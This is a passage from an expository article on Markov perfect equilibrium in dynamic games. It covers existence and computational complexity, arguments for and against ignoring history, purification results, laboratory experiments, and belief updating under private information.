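where the sum runs over all of the player's actions b. An incumbent that always fights would gain 10 by always accommodating, so the rule raises the probability of Accommodate from 0 to 10/11. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. At that point all gains must be zero. To see why, note that among the actions a player uses in a state, at least one does no better than the strategy itself. The rule adds nothing to the probability of that action and divides it by 1 plus the total gains, so the probability can stay the same only if the total is zero.

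Maskin and Tirole find an equilibrium of the endless game by first cutting the game off after T periods. They work backwards from the end, always selecting the same equilibrium after histories that belong to the same state, and then let T grow. With discounting, the cut-off matters less and less, and a limit of the equilibria of the shortened games is an equilibrium of the endless game. For example, with k periods left, entering the incumbent's market is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(k−1), which is 0.9 for k = 2, about 5.5 for k = 10, and close to 9 for large k.

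The limit is a Markov equilibrium because players need to remember at least as much when the horizon is longer. Histories that are equivalent in the endless game are therefore also equivalent in the shortened games. Players treat these histories alike in each shortened game, and so also in the limit.

Strategies found this way may depend on the date. In the circle game, the player who moves in the last period stops, the one before passes, the one before that stops, and so on. In the limit, the players stop in every second period and pass in between, without randomizing. To show that stationary equilibria exist, Maskin and Tirole instead use an argument from the literature on stochastic games. They require each player to behave the same way every time, add small random mistakes, and let the mistakes shrink to zero.

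### Games with a continuum of states

Fink's theorem does not cover games in which the state can be, say, any number between 0 and 1. Economists use many such models, and for a long time nobody knew whether they always had stationary equilibria. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, showed that some do not.

In Levy's first example, many players take turns in a fixed order. The state consists of whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of 1s and −1s. The current player chooses Left or Right. Then either the game ends or the first number drops off the sequence and the next player moves. Roughly, a player wants to match the next player's choice if the first number is 1 and to do the opposite if it is −1. There are so many players that rewards from a player's next turn hardly matter.

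The difficulty is easiest to see if nobody randomizes. Each player's choice then depends on the next player's, so reversing any number in the sequence, however far along, reverses the current player's choice. Expected payoffs are well defined only if strategies are measurable, a mild regularity condition. But if the sequence is random, one can predict the choice of a measurable strategy almost perfectly from a long enough initial part of the sequence. Reversing a number beyond that part would therefore almost never change the choice, which contradicts the requirement that it always does. Letting players randomize does not solve the problem, because Levy sets the payoffs so that whatever the next player intends, the current player strictly prefers one action for at least one of the two possible values of the first number.

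This game does not have even a close approximate stationary equilibrium, and small changes to the payoffs, the transition probabilities or the discount factor do not create one. It also has no subgame perfect equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state and the date. Levy notes that such games do have equilibria in history-dependent strategies, so the Markov restriction is what rules out an equilibrium here.

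States change without randomness in this example. Many economists assume enough noise to make the transitions "absolutely continuous", meaning that one probability distribution over states gives positive probability to every set of states that play could move into with positive probability. Approximate stationary equilibria then exist. Levy offered a second example to show that exact ones may not, but Andrew McLennan found a serious error in it. *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium: Two Examples"* (Levy and McLennan, 2014) replaced it with an eight-player game that has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor.

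In the new game, the state is a number t between 0 and 1 that only increases, and all payoffs are zero once it reaches 1. Current rewards depend on a function of t that is as jagged as the path of a particle in Brownian motion. Expected future payoffs average over later states, so they change much more smoothly with t and almost never match the jagged function. Levy and McLennan show that in a stationary equilibrium, this mismatch would make a certain sum of squares increase with t until t = 1. But the sum must be zero at t = 1 and can never be negative, so no stationary equilibrium exists.

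### How many equilibria there are

Finite games can have more than one Markov perfect equilibrium, and in special cases infinitely many. For example, if the entrant earned exactly 0 instead of 1 when the incumbent accommodates, it would be indifferent between entering and staying out, and any probability of entering would be part of an equilibrium. Any change to that payoff, however small, removes the tie. Doraszelski and Escobar (2010) proved in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* that for almost all payoffs, a finite discounted game has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and that these change only slightly when the payoffs change slightly.

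A finite number can still be very large. Suppose two drivers go through ten states in a fixed cycle and in each state want to choose the same side of the road. Each state has three equilibria (both left, both right, and one in which both choose at random). Since nothing the drivers do affects which state comes next, any combination of one equilibrium per state is an equilibrium of the whole game, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 stationary equilibria.

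### How hard equilibria are to compute

Two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss are relatively easy to solve. Shapley's method starts with guesses for the values of the states, solves the one-shot game in each state, uses the results as new guesses, and repeats. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) explains why this works only when interests are opposed. In that case, all equilibria of a one-shot game give a player the same payoff, so each update has a definite result and brings the guesses closer to the true values. In other games, a state may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the update is not well defined.

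Researchers usually describe the difficulty of the general problem in terms of PPAD, a class of problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced. A network of one-way roads illustrates the class. Each junction has at most one road leading in and at most one leading out, so the network consists of separate routes and loops. Given a junction where a route starts, the task is to find any other junction where a route starts or ends. One must exist because the given route has to end somewhere. A short program can compute the junctions before and after any given junction, but with 2^100 junctions, or about 10^30, following the route could take far too long.

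PPAD consists of the problems that translate efficiently into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for them all.

To place Markov perfect equilibrium in this class, Deng and colleagues divide the set of all strategies into tiny cells. They label each corner of a cell with the player, state and action whose probability falls most under their rule for shifting probability. A method by van der Laan and Talman uses these labels to link the cells into routes, and strategies in the cells where the routes end are close to an equilibrium. Deng and colleagues conclude that the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP-hardness would imply NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

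Their proof that the problem is PPAD-hard needs only one-shot games. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that it is also PPAD-hard when two players take turns, even with a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed level of accuracy. The difficulty here comes from the way choices in different states depend on one another, as in the circle game. Each state on its own is easy, since one player just picks the best action.

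The proof builds games that imitate electronic circuits, with the probability of an action serving as a signal. In the NOT gate of Hansen and Nie's simpler version, player 1 chooses between a fixed reward and moving to a state where player 2 might choose an action that rewards player 1. The incoming signal is the probability that player 2 chooses that action. Player 1 gives up the fixed reward when this probability is high and takes it when it is low, so the probability of taking the fixed reward is the inverted signal. An equilibrium of the whole game gives a consistent set of signals for the circuit. Finding such a set is PPAD-hard, so finding an equilibrium is too.

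Hansen and Nie also showed that finding strategies within about 0.0006 of an equilibrium is PPAD-hard when rewards are between 0 and 1 and payoffs are expressed as per-period averages. For two players who take turns, finding an exact stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete. With four players, it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number.

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the players to ignore the date. In games where players take turns, working backwards from a distant final period quickly gives an approximate equilibrium in strategies that depend on the state and the date. By Daskalakis and colleagues' formula, ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) periods are enough for an accuracy of ε, or about 46 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. In the circle game, players who keep track of odd and even periods can alternate between stopping and passing, while players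 who ignore the date have to pass with probability 8 − √56.

Less demanding equilibria can also be hard to compute. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random device recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Such equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved that stationary Markov versions are PPAD-hard to find in games with several states. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when there are only two players, each has two actions, and only one controls how the state changes.

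Farina and colleagues also describe an easier alternative for games with a single controller. The players draw a shared random number at the start and use it to select the stationary Markov strategies they all follow from then on. Learning algorithms can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind, but it is not a Markov equilibrium, because the players' actions in a given state depend on the number drawn at the start.

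## What is gained and lost by ignoring the rest of history

Players who look only at the state cannot punish one another for past behaviour unless that behaviour changed the state. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much they can lose as a result. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so both defect if they play only once.

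If they play forever, they can follow a different rule: cooperate until someone defects, and defect forever afterwards. As long as both cooperate, each earns 2 per period, or 2/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects earns 3 once and 1 per period from then on. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, so the discount factor γ must be at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can only lose by cooperating, so the rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium when γ is at least 1/2.

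In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection. The players' moves don't affect which actions or payoffs are available later, so the state never changes. An opponent with a Markov strategy therefore doesn't react to past moves, and defecting gains a player 1 today without reducing later payoffs. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, permanent defection gives each player 10, compared with 20 from permanent cooperation.

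Markov players can still punish when past actions remain in the state. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a game in which two players take turns to move and each action stays in force until the same player moves again. Each player can cooperate in one of two ways or defect. If both cooperate in the first way, each earns 11 per period. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector earns 20 and the cooperator loses 20. Mutual defection earns 0. The state is the other player's current action, so copying that action is a Markov strategy. At γ = 0.6, continued cooperation is worth 11/0.4 = 27.5, while a defector gets 20 once and nothing afterwards. After a defection, trying to restore cooperation would lose a player 20 now and gain only 0.6 × 27.5 = 16.5 later, so the player does better by defecting too. Copying is therefore a Markov perfect equilibrium that sustains cooperation.

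### The case for the restriction

Maskin and Tirole give several practical reasons for studying Markov equilibria. Games that last many periods often have a huge number of subgame perfect equilibria, and the Markov restriction can reduce them to a few, which sharpens the model's predictions. The restriction also leaves fewer quantities to estimate from data and makes models easier to simulate.

They also give three reasons of principle for using Markov strategies. One is simplicity, since these strategies depend on as few variables as rational play allows. A machine playing the punishing rule in the prisoner's dilemma must remember whether anyone has ever defected, while one that always defects needs no memory.

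Another reason to ignore history is that bygones are bygones. Maskin and Tirole argue that if the rest of the game looks the same after two histories, players should play it the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game after a defection is identical to the game at the start, but the punishing rule gives each player 10 after a defection and 20 at the start. Both players would gain by forgetting the defection and starting again. But if they expected to do so, the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. The principle therefore rules out both the punishment, which hurts everyone, and the cooperation that depends on it.

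The last reason is that minor causes should have minor effects. This principle also answers an objection to the Markov restriction. Suppose the gain from defecting is a billionth larger if anyone has defected before. Whether anyone has defected is now payoff-relevant, so the punishing rule becomes a Markov strategy, and cooperation becomes a Markov perfect equilibrium. Almost any small change to the payoffs similarly makes every history a separate state, so the restriction excludes nothing. Maskin and Tirole reply that one should consider only equilibria of the changed game that are close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original. In this example, only permanent defection qualifies, since a billionth is too little to justify a switch from cooperating to defecting.

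The reply works only if the changed game has an equilibrium close to the original one. Maskin and Tirole prove that it usually does in games with a fixed last period and a given grouping of histories into states. For almost all payoffs that produce this grouping, the game has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and every game with slightly different payoffs has a Markov perfect equilibrium near each of them.

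The exceptions involve ties. In a version of Maskin and Tirole's counterexample, player 1 chooses U or D, then player 2 sees that choice and chooses L or R. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses U | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If player 2 prefers, however slightly, to answer U with L and D with R, player 1 chooses U, which yields 1 rather than 0.5. If player 2 is exactly indifferent, U and D lead to the same state, so a Markov strategy must answer both in the same way. Player 1 then chooses D, which yields 0.5 more than U whatever the answer is.

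Ariel Rubinstein raised a different objection, which Maskin and Tirole quote at length. Suppose two people are bargaining over a sum of money, and player 1's strategy is to demand 50% every time, whatever has happened. If player 1 has in fact demanded 60% in each of the first 17 periods, and player 2 still treats the strategy as a correct prediction, player 2 must expect a demand of 50% in period 18. The assumption therefore makes player 2's beliefs passive as well as player 1's behaviour simple. In Rubinstein's view, this removes much of what such games are supposed to model, namely how people change their expectations with experience.

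Maskin and Tirole are sympathetic, but they think that Rubinstein is describing a different game, in which players do not know each other's preferences. The right concept for that game is Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which beliefs do change. Suppose player 2 starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that player 1 is a stubborn type who always demands 60%, and that an ordinary player 1 would do so one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance that player 1 is stubborn rises to 34% after one such demand, 84% after two and 98% after three. This answers the objection when player 2 has something to learn about player 1. If player 2 is certain of player 1's preferences and strategy, the 17 demands still count as 17 unrelated mistakes, and it is hard to believe that a real bargainer would see them that way.

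### How small private payoffs can make memory useless

None of these arguments shows that rational players would have to ignore the past. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that they would have to in one class of games, if each player's payoffs include small elements that nobody else can see.

Their main example is the chain-store game described earlier, in which each competitor knows only what happened in the previous period. A competitor gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain accommodates it, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights. The chain gets 1 if the competitor stays out and 0 if it accommodates an entrant. Suppose the chain gets −1 if it fights, and its discount factor is 0.8.

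A simple threat to fight does not work here. Suppose competitors enter only if the chain accommodated the previous one. The chain's best reply is to fight every entrant, because a single fight costs 1 and keeps all later competitors out. But a competitor that expects a fight should stay out even if the chain accommodated the previous one, so the competitors' strategy is not a best reply to the chain's.

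Random choices get around this problem. Suppose the chain fights half the time, whatever has happened before. Entering is then worth 1 on average, the same as staying out, so competitors are willing to do either. Suppose they stay out unless the chain accommodated in the previous period, in which case they enter with probability 0.625. Fighting lowers the chain's payoff today by 1 but raises the probability that the next competitor stays out by 0.625. The chain gets 1 when a competitor stays out and loses 1 when it fights, a difference of 2. The discounted benefit of fighting is therefore 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 1, which equals today's loss, so the chain is willing to fight half the time. If the first competitor stays out, no competitor ever enters.

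This equilibrium depends on two ties in payoffs. After the chain accommodates, the next competitor becomes more likely to enter, although its chance of facing a fight is still one half. The competitor neither gains nor loses by changing its behavior in this way.

To test whether such an equilibrium is plausible, Bhaskar and colleagues use John Harsanyi's idea that someone who seems to choose at random may really be responding to small changes in payoffs that nobody else can see. Suppose each competitor gets a small random bonus for staying out and the chain gets one for fighting. The bonuses are redrawn every period, and each player learns its own just before choosing. The argument against the random equilibrium then has four steps.

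1. The next competitor will see what the chain does today but not what happened yesterday. Yesterday's outcome therefore has no effect on what the chain gains by fighting today.
2. With a random bonus, the chain almost never faces an exact tie. It has one best choice, which depends on the bonus and not on yesterday's outcome.
3. Today's competitor therefore faces the same chance of a fight whatever happened yesterday. Its own bonus breaks any tie, so it also ignores yesterday.
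4. If competitors ignore the past, fighting deters nobody. When the bonuses are much smaller than the cost of a fight, the chain always accommodates and every competitor enters.

The argument works however small the bonuses are. As they shrink to zero, no equilibrium of the game with bonuses comes close to the one in which the chain deters entry, and only the Markov equilibrium survives.

In their general theorem, Bhaskar and colleagues prove that every purifiable equilibrium is Markov in games where only one player moves at a time and social memory is finite. Social memory is finite if every player, except possibly one, lives for a limited number of periods and sees nothing that happened before. An equilibrium is purifiable if there are private payoff shocks, independent across players and periods, such that the games with these shocks have equilibria that approach the original one as the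 shocks shrink to zero.

The proof works backwards. Eventually, nobody remembers a past event that does not affect payoffs, except perhaps the one long-lived player, who has no reason to react to something that nobody else reacts to. The last short-lived player who remembers the event therefore has no later reactions to consider, and the payoff shock breaks any tie between actions, so this player ignores the event too. The same reasoning applies to the player before, and so on back to the time of the event.

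Adding the previous period's outcome to the state makes the random equilibrium count as Markov. But Bhaskar and colleagues show that shocks still eliminate this equilibrium if they don't depend on the added information.

All the conditions matter, including finite memory. If the competitors could remember everything, the same random equilibrium would be purifiable. Finite memory is a strong assumption, since firms keep records and people talk to their successors. Bhaskar and colleagues reply that communication need not be honest, because an owner selling a firm would like to report whatever history makes it look most valuable. They conjecture that buyers would learn nothing reliable about the distant past.

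It also matters that players see signals only of the latest action. In another of their examples, each player can pay 1 to give the previous player 2, and sees only how many of the last two players paid. Each player pays if both did and not otherwise. If one player fails to pay, the next sees a total of one and concludes that the previous player was the one who didn't pay. The player after that will see a total of at most one and not pay, so paying now would bring no reward. Cooperation survives small shocks in this game, even though memories are short and the strategies are not Markov.

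The shocks must also affect the decision in question. Bhaskar and colleagues apply their result to Maskin and Tirole's model of two firms that take turns choosing quantities, where a random change in costs affects the best quantity. The result does not carry over to the version in which the firms set prices for identical products, because a firm that charges more than its rival sells nothing, and a change in its costs does not affect its profit for that period.

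#### Why simultaneous moves are different

The argument fails when players move at the same time. Suppose the competitor and the chain choose simultaneously, and the next competitor sees both choices. If the last competitor stayed out and the chain was ready to fight, the next competitor also stays out and the chain is again ready to fight. Otherwise, the competitor enters and the chain accommodates, in that period and every later one.

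Suppose being ready to fight costs the chain 1 per period, so it earns 1 instead of 2 while competitors stay out. Once they start entering, it earns 0. If the chain stopped preparing, it would gain 1 today and lose 1 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.8, the present value of those losses is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is more than the gain. The chain therefore strictly prefers to be ready, and the competitor strictly prefers to stay out because it expects a fight. Small shocks cannot overturn strict preferences, so the equilibrium survives.

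When the players take turns, the chain decides after the competitor has already entered, so yesterday's outcome makes no difference to it. If they move at the same time, each takes yesterday into account because the other does too. The punishing rule in the prisoner's dilemma survives for the same reason. It needs only one period of memory, because "cooperate if both of us cooperated last time" has the same effect. Cavallo and colleagues' taxi drivers all report at the same time, so this theorem gives them no reason to ignore the past either.

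### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested whether people actually ignore the past by having volunteers play such games for money. They usually end each game at random, and a 75% chance of continuing after each period takes the place of a discount factor of 0.75.

In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) used a game in which Markov players and players who punish should react in opposite ways to the same change in the rules. At Caltech and Columbia, 129 students each played ten games in groups of three or five. In every period, each person divided 20 units (16 in the larger groups) between private consumption and a common stock. The stock never wore out, and a stock of g paid each person 4√g per period. Some groups could only add to the stock, while in others each person could also withdraw up to an equal share of it.

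The Markov predictions depend on how much one more unit in the stock, g, is worth to the person who contributes it. The unit raises the contributor's payoff by about 2/√g per period. If nobody can withdraw it, the benefit lasts forever and is worth (2/√g)/0.25 = 8/√g. This equals the cost of 1 when g = 64, so the stock should approach 64. If people can withdraw, a group of three will contribute less next period to bring the stock back to its usual level, so the contributor gets back only a third of the unit. The benefit then equals the cost when 2/√g + 0.75/3 = 1, which gives a stock of about 7. The best level for the group is 576, because all three members benefit from every unit.

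Players who use punishments should do better when they can withdraw. They can threaten to run the stock down to 7 if anyone contributes too little, and Battaglini and colleagues calculate that this threat could sustain a stock of 520 in a group of three. Without withdrawals, the worst punishment is to stop contributing. Markov players should build up a larger stock when withdrawals are impossible, while players in the best subgame perfect equilibrium should build up at least as much when withdrawals are possible.

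The table compares the stock after about ten periods with the Markov equilibrium and with the efficient path.

| Group size | Withdrawals | Markov equilibrium | Observed median | Efficient path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Possible | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| 5 | Possible | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| 3 | Impossible | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| 5 | Impossible | 42 | 350 | 800 |

The two sets of rules produced a large difference in the direction that Markov perfect equilibrium predicts. Where withdrawals were possible, the stock ended up fairly close to the Markov level, but where they were impossible, it was seven or eight times that level. Part of this gap arose because people contributed too much at the start and could not take it back. That can't explain all of it, because they kept contributing after the stock had passed 64, and they built up even more in later games, when they had more experience.

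For a given stock, people also contributed more if their group had contributed more in the previous period. An extra unit in the group's average contribution was associated with an estimated 0.2 to 0.3 more units contributed where withdrawals were possible, and about 1.3 more where they were not. Under a Markov strategy, the previous period's contributions would not matter once the stock is known.

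Battaglini and colleagues then ran a more direct test, in which 54 subjects played a one-period version of the game with withdrawals. The payoff included what the final stock would be worth in the Markov equilibrium of the long game. A Markov player should contribute the same in both versions, but in the short one players cannot reward or punish each other later. In groups of three that started with a stock of 10, the average contribution was 0.7 in the long game and 2.1 in the short one, a difference that was not statistically significant. At a stock of 35, people added 4.2 on average in the long game and withdrew 7.5 in the short one. Only a few groups in the long game reached such a high stock, and they may have been the best at cooperating.

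Other games with many states give broadly similar results. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020), people drew on a shared resource and could have used its history to support efficient use, but they found it hard to cooperate. The most common behaviour was consistent with equilibrium Markov strategies, even when the incentives to cooperate were large, although these strategies became less popular as the incentives grew. Battaglini and colleagues report that Vespa also observed that people may be able to cooperate when they have two actions to choose from but not when they have three, and suggest that people may find punishments too complicated to organize when there are many possible actions.

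Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, ran an experiment on the kind of model that economists use to study how firms enter and leave a market. The Markov restriction matters most in practice here, because economists rely on it when they estimate firms' costs from their behaviour. If the firms were rewarding and punishing one another, the estimates could be wrong. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, list this experiment among those in which equilibrium Markov strategies approximate behaviour well.

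People behave quite differently in games that are closer to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) added one state to that dilemma. These were the payoffs in cents, with a player's own payoff first.

| State | Both cooperate | Player defects, other cooperates | Player cooperates, other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
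| Low | 100, 100 | 125, 30 | 30, 125 | 60, 60 |
| High | 200, 200 | 280, 130 | 130, 280 | 190, 190 |

The game started in the low state. It moved to the high state if both players cooperated, and back to the low state if both defected. Even Markov players have a reason to cooperate in the low state, because doing so leads to better payoffs. In the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, they cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, so the game alternates between the two.

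Only about a fifth of the players' sequences of choices fitted this equilibrium. Most people tried to stay in the high state by cooperating there as long as the other player did. When people used Markov strategies, they almost always used the equilibrium one. Vespa and Wilson then changed the payoffs so that a player's choice no longer affected the other player's payoff in the same period, and Markov play became more common. They also note that Markov play seems more common in games with many states, which fits the results on public goods and shared resources.

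A 2019 experiment tested whether people understand how their choices affect the state. It had 252 subjects and six versions of a game, and permanent defection was the only Markov perfect equilibrium in all of them. The state depended on the players' choices in two versions, changed at random in two, and stayed fixed throughout each game in two. One version of each pair was "easy" and the other "difficult". In the difficult versions, a player who defected against a cooperator in the high state earned 50 cents more than in the easy versions, and the cooperator earned 50 cents less. With these payoffs, threats could support cooperation in the high state only if the players' choices affected the state.

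The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five of the 15 games that each person played.

| What determines the state | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The players' choices | 63% | 61% |
| Chance, every period | 56% | 38% |
| Fixed for the whole game | 60% | 35% |

In the Markov equilibrium, every number in the table would be zero, but people cooperated far more and cut back mainly where the difficult payoffs made threats too weak. Both the level of cooperation and the way it changed suggest that people used strategies that depend on history. Still, cooperation was well below the 100% that such strategies could have supported in the easy versions. About a quarter of choices in the high state were also cooperative even where no equilibrium could support them.

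In the games with a fixed state, payoffs in the low state were the same in the easy and difficult versions, so a person playing a whole game in that state faced the same problem in both. Yet 64% of choices there were cooperative in the easy version and only 46% in the difficult one. The gap was absent at the start of the sessions and appeared as people gained experience of the high state. Where the state changed at random, many pairs cooperated in the low state at first, defected when they reached the high state, and kept defecting after they returned to the low state. A single state in which threats fail can therefore push behaviour towards the Markov equilibrium in the other states too.

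## Beliefs about what the other agents see

The players in those experiments all saw the current state, but a taxi driver sees only their own cab's position and has to infer the rest of the state. Clause (b) of Cavallo and colleagues' definition requires agents to make such inferences by Bayes' rule.

Suppose Carla and Dan run neighbouring workshops. Each week Dan's orders are either High or Low, and only he knows which. He may then bid for a delivery van, and Carla sees whether he does. He bids with probability 0.8 if his orders are High and 0.2 if they are Low. His orders stay the same from one week to the next with probability 0.9. At the start, Carla thinks High and Low are equally likely.

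She gets from one week's belief to the next in two steps:

1. Condition on what Dan did, using his strategy. The overall probability of a bid is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, of which High accounts for 0.4. After a bid, the probability of High is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.
2. Push this belief forward through the transition probabilities. Next week's orders are High if they were High and stayed so, or were Low and switched, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

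If Dan does not bid, the same steps give 0.2 and then 0.26. In general, let b(s_j) be the belief that agent j is in state s_j, and let σ_j(a_j | s_j) be the probability that j's strategy picks action a_j in that state. After a_j, the belief for the next period is

b′(s_j′) = Σ b(s_j) σ_j(a_j | s_j) τ_j(s_j, a_j, s_j′) / Σ b(s_j) σ_j(a_j | s_j),

where both sums run over j's possible states s_j.

Suppose that in the second week Carla can pay 0.5 for a contract that pays 1 if Dan's orders are High. She expects to gain 0.24 by buying it after a bid and to lose 0.24 by buying it after no bid. Her own orders may be the same in both cases, so if her strategy depends only on her own state, she must act the same way in both. Always buying and never buying both earn 0 on average, while buying only after a bid earns 0.12.

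Strategies that depend only on an agent's own state are therefore not optimal in general. They are optimal in some cases, such as when agents with independent chains observe nothing about one another, or when an agent's best choice doesn't depend on the others' states. Otherwise the state has to include the agent's belief about the others.

The belief adds only one number to what Carla must track, even though there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible bidding records for Dan after 50 weeks. If Dan bids in the first week but not in the second, Carla's belief for the third week is 0.43. If he bids only in the second week, it is 0.57, because recent actions are more informative about the present.

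Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, study strategies that depend on an agent's own current state and on beliefs that all agents share. They prove that these simpler strategies can produce any expected payoffs that history-dependent strategies can. The result does not extend to equilibria, because the simpler strategies may give agents new reasons to deviate.

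### The meaning of an action depends on the strategy

Carla's calculation uses Dan's strategy as well as his action. If he bid with probability 0.8 whatever his orders were, a bid would leave her belief at 0.5. If he bid mainly when his orders were Low, a bid would lower it. She cannot see his strategy, but in equilibrium she predicts it correctly.

Dan can also bid to influence what Carla believes. Economists call it signalling when actions reveal private information that others then use. In Michael Spence's classic example, a worker gets an education to convince employers that she is capable.

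*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) works out when signalling can occur. Dan's orders need not affect Carla's payoffs directly, as long as they affect his own future payoffs, because she can then use them to predict his behaviour. If his orders were redrawn at random every week, she could learn nothing about next week from this week's bid, so he would have nothing to signal.

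Vasal and colleagues use the term "Markov perfect equilibrium" only for games in which beliefs do not depend on strategies. For other games, they use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs.

### When Bayes' rule gives no answer

Now suppose Dan always bids, whether his orders are High or Low. Carla's belief then stays at 0.5. If he fails to bid one week, the formula involves dividing by zero, but she still needs a belief to decide whether to buy the contract.

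Carla's choice of belief can determine whether an equilibrium holds. Suppose the contract costs 0.4 and Dan gains 1 if Carla buys it. Bidding costs him 0.2 if his orders are High and 0.6 if they are Low. If he always bids, Carla expects High orders next week with probability 0.5, so she buys. Dan then nets 0.8 if his orders are High and 0.4 if they are Low.

- If Carla takes a missing bid to mean Low, her belief for next week is 0.1 and she does not buy. Dan would get 0 by not bidding, so he bids, and the equilibrium stands.
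- If Carla draws no conclusion from a missing bid, her belief stays at 0.5 and she buys anyway. Dan can then save the cost of bidding, so the equilibrium fails.

The threshold is a belief of 0.375 in High just after the missing bid, which becomes 0.4 the next week. In such cases, Vasal and colleagues generally skip the first step and only push the old belief forward, as in the second bullet. They point out that a different rule would produce a different set of equilibria.

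Perfect Bayesian equilibrium restricts these beliefs only a little. Ouyang and colleagues' definition amounts to clauses (a) and (b) plus one rule. After a surprise, an agent must give zero probability to anything that no sequence of actions could have caused. If everyone knows that a cab was 50 kilometres away five minutes ago, an agent can't believe after any surprise that it is now at the station.

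The formula applies again right after the surprise. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, explain that an agent who sees something it thought impossible revises its view of what the others did in the past, but still expects them to follow their equilibrium strategies in future. Suppose a missing bid has lowered Carla's belief to 0.1, and Dan bids again the following week. Since he is supposed to bid in every state, this bid is uninformative, so her belief for the week after must be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and she cannot reset it to 0.5.

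These requirements allow both of Carla's readings of a missing bid. Stricter concepts restrict her beliefs according to who could have gained from the surprising action. Suppose that bidding still costs Dan 0.2 if his orders are High, but earns him an extra 0.2 if they are Low, because he can rent out the van. With Low orders he gets 1.2 by bidding and at most 1 by not bidding, so he could gain from not bidding only if his orders are High. Under the intuitive criterion, Carla must then take a missing bid to mean High. She would buy, Dan would stop bidding when his orders are High, and the equilibrium in which he always bids would fail. With the original costs, Dan could gain from not bidding whether his orders are High or Low, so the criterion allows both beliefs.

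### Experiments with private results

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) deals with this problem in a game about learning. Two players take turns choosing between a safe option, which pays nothing, and a risky one, which costs money to try. The risky option is either good and sometimes pays a prize, or bad and never does. Each player sees what the other chooses but not what the other wins. A single prize proves that the risky option is good, so the winner should choose it every time from then on.

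Renault and colleagues first construct an equilibrium in which players take most departures from the expected sequence as proof that the deviator has won a prize, provided the deviator has tried the risky option before. Players draw this conclusion even when the deviator switches to the safe option, which no winner would sensibly do. Sequential equilibrium, a concept somewhat stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium, allows this belief, but Renault and colleagues exclude it from what they call a reasonable equilibrium. There, a player who sees the other choose the safe option concludes that all the other's earlier attempts failed. If the other then goes straight back to the risky option, the player treats that attempt as uninformative.

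When each agent can act only on its own current state, players sometimes have to randomize in equilibrium, even though the game without this restriction always has an equilibrium in which nobody does.

Private results also lead to more experimentation. Suppose an attempt costs 1, a good option pays 4 half the time, the discount factor is 0.8 per round, and the option is good with probability 0.34. Renault and colleagues' formulas imply that a player acting alone should try the option if it is good with probability at least 0.25. One failure lowers this probability to 0.20, so both players then give up if results are public.

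If results are private, player 2 does not know that player 1 has failed. Player 1 would have made the first attempt in any case, so player 2's belief remains 0.34. Player 1's next choice will reveal the first result, which makes a second attempt less valuable now and raises player 2's threshold to 1/3. Since 0.34 is still above 1/3, player 2 also tries, and the players give up only after two failures. Renault and colleagues prove that if the option is bad, players make at least as many attempts in any Nash equilibrium with private results as they would with public ones.

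### The public belief as a state

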